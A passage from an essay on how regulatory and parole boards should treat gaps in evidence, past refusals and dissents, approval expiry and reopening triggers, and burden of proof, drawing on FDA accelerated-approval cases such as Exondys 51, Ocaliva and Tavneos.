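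The board should apply the same rule to its own papers. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* found that records of some meetings with the maker of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, appeared to be missing from the file. FDA records showed 13 meetings with the company, but congressional investigators found at least 40, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*.

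### Keeping old doubts in the file

A board should send its refusals and dissents to the next board, along with the reasons for them. A board with no record of earlier refusals will put too much trust in a pass that comes after them, as the example of repeated attempts showed.

Forzinity, a drug for a genetic disorder called Barth syndrome, shows why the reasons for past refusals matter as well as their number. The FDA refused to consider the first application in 2021, later rejected a second, and granted accelerated approval to a third in September 2025. When it rejected the second, it suggested judging the drug by the strength of a leg muscle, so the later approval was not simply luck. A later reviewer who saw only the approval would not know that the drug had failed by other measures, and being told that it was "refused twice" would not explain why the FDA changed its mind.

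Dissents are useful in the same way. FDA staff thought that Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, would need to raise a muscle protein to at least 10 per cent of its normal level to be reasonably likely to help. In trials the protein reached less than 1 per cent, and the FDA approved the drug in 2016 anyway. The staff's objection gave later reviewers a specific question to ask of any new trial.

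The inspector general raised concerns about three of the 24 accelerated approvals it examined, including Exondys 51 and Aduhelm. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its reviewers, its advisers or both. Two are now off the market, and the third has a delayed trial. This doesn't prove that dissenters are usually right, because the inspector general chose these three partly because of their troubled histories. To find out how often dissenters are right, someone would also have to count the drugs that worked well after staff had objected to them.

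If five boards repeat one reviewer's doubt, new members may mistake it for five separate doubts, just as they can mistake five renewals of one file for five reviews. Dissenters should therefore name the evidence their doubt rests on and the evidence that would resolve it. Before voting, new members could read the main file and then the old dissents, so that they form their own view but still see the warning.

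### Reviewing the whole system

A board that examines only what has changed can miss a dangerous combination of old and new parts, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The value-of-information example gives a rough idea of how often to do a full review. Suppose each change has a 1 per cent chance of creating a serious fault that a review of the change alone would miss. After three changes the accumulated risk is 3 per cent, and a full review that costs 1 and catches 80 per cent of faults is already worthwhile. After ten changes the risk is 9.6 per cent, and the board would do better to withdraw approval than to continue without a review.

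A more expensive review should come less often. If a review costs 3 instead of 1, it becomes worthwhile after six changes. Real boards don't know the chance per change, but setting an interval matters more than getting it exactly right, because no single small change will seem to justify a full review.

### Expiry and reopening

An approval that lasts until somebody withdraws it favours whoever benefits from delay. Under the 2022 law, the FDA can withdraw a drug whose trial is late, but the drug stays on sale unless the agency acts. Exondys 51 was still on the market in 2026, although its maker, Sarepta, had not produced the confirmatory evidence on time. If the approval had carried an expiry date, Sarepta would have had to ask for more time, and the FDA would have had to give a reason for granting it.

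Expiry works only if renewal involves new evidence. The BBA reviewed its certificate every three years and still learned nothing about fire. An automatic cut-off could also take a useful drug away from patients because a trial was slow to recruit. A reasonable compromise is to set the expiry date shortly after the trial is due and allow extensions only by a recorded decision, with the cause of the delay stated.

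When a board approves a product, it should name the events that would reopen the approval before it expires. Otherwise it will have to decide what a bad result means when people already depend on the product. The FDA gave the liver drug Ocaliva accelerated approval in 2016. In 2024 its confirmatory trial failed, advisers voted that the data did not support full approval, and the FDA refused to grant it. The agency still left the drug on sale while it considered more data, and asked the company to withdraw it only in 2025, after finding further safety problems.

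The FDA gave full approval to Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and extended it to more patients even though the drug had missed the main target of its confirmatory trial. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency abruptly demanded that shipments stop, then partly backed down when families protested. Kaltenboeck and colleagues use the case to show that sudden changes outside normal procedure can cause trouble.

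Nobody can write a rule for every ambiguous result, and comparison with untreated patients did suggest that Ocaliva helped. So when a named event occurs, the board should have to hold a new review by a fixed date, with the outcome left open. For a drug, the events might be a failed trial, a missed enrolment target or a set number of liver injuries.

Enrolment is easy to check. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, on condition that its maker run a long safety study, although agency experts had objected that the safety data were limited. (This condition was separate from the accelerated scheme, which usually concerns benefit.) *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that only 21 of 300 planned patients had enrolled by the autumn of 2025. The FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly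 or probably linked to the drug, one of the risks the study was supposed to measure. A target of 100 patients after two years would have exposed the slow enrolment much earlier.

### The harm that caution does

Each of these rules can delay approval, and patients can die waiting. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval had gained 263,000 years of life for 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each. Merck says that its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner than it otherwise would have. Boards may well give delay too little weight, because they rarely hear about the people who died waiting, whereas the victims of a bad approval are identifiable and have lawyers.

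A board should count the loss from delay in each case, as the example at the start of this section does. If the loss from waiting for the test were 7 instead of 1, testing first would have a negative value at a 10 per cent chance of harm, and conditional approval would look much better. When patients will die within a year and have no other treatment, a board can reasonably accept a gap in the evidence that it should not accept for a new painkiller. The American law allows for this by requiring the FDA to consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether other treatments exist.

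Strict conditions can also be hardest for small applicants to meet. Fewer than 150 people in the United States have Barth syndrome, and Forzinity's maker had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive only on approval. If the rules had required the trial to be running before approval, the company could not have started it. Stricter conditions might even hide gaps in evidence by shifting drugs to ordinary approval, which can leave much the same gap with less obligation to fill it. Most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were ordinary approvals of wider uses, based on surrogates, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

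In parole, gaps in the record often harm prisoners who had no part in causing them. If the police don't send a statement, the prisoner stays in his cell. A panel that is missing a document should first ask whether anything the document might plausibly contain would change the decision. If not, it should decide without it. If so, it should adjourn with a deadline, because a refusal can leave the prisoner waiting two years for the next review, while an adjournment might take two months.

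A longer file can also make a board worse informed. Glyn Razzell's parole dossier ran to 1,187 pages. Suppose each of three panel members has time to read only a quarter of such a file carefully, and they choose their quarters independently. The chance that at least one of them reads a given crucial page is 58 per cent, and the chance that all three do is under 2 per cent. If anyone finds the page, usually only one member does. The others then don't know the fact, even though it was in everybody's file, and groups have difficulty bringing such unshared facts into a discussion. A board that asks for more documents therefore needs a short index of what each one could change, or members who divide the reading openly and report back.

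### Who should lose by a gap?

Lawyers separate the duty to produce evidence from the question of who loses if doubt remains. A board should do the same, because the party that wants approval is sometimes not the one that can supply the missing evidence.

For most products, both burdens should fall on the manufacturer. It runs the tests, can repeat them if the results are unclear, and earns money from the approval. If every gap it could have filled counts against it, it has a reason to fill them. The public can't run the tests and may not know what it is exposed to, as the residents of Grenfell Tower did not. The argument is weaker when patients badly need the product, because a refusal hurts them as well as the company.

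A prisoner controls much less of the evidence. The state keeps the court papers and police files and is also the party seeking to keep him in prison, so it should have the duty to produce them. If it fails, the panel should not count the gap for or against him, because a lost file is not evidence of how dangerous he is. If the remaining evidence leaves a real risk that he will rape or kill someone, the panel should not release him, even if a clerk is to blame for the missing papers, because that would not lessen the harm to a victim.

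Missing evidence is hardest to deal with when the prisoner did not cause the gap, and no rule about the burden of proof makes that case fair. A panel in England and Wales must be satisfied that the risk is minimal, so it must refuse release if serious doubt remains. The state can keep that doubt from lasting by giving the panel power to set deadlines and by holding any body that misses them accountable. If the prisoner caused the gap himself, as Worboys did by hiding his other victims, the panel may fairly count the concealment against him.

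Doctors fall between the two. A doctor can't make a former hospital report him, but he can usually give the new hospital permission to ask for his records. If he refuses, the new hospital has reason to worry. If he agrees and the old hospital doesn't reply, the new hospital can infer much less about him from the silence, and could let him start under supervision while it pursues the records. Losing some independence for a few months because of someone else's failure is unfair to him, but much less unfair than being refused the job.
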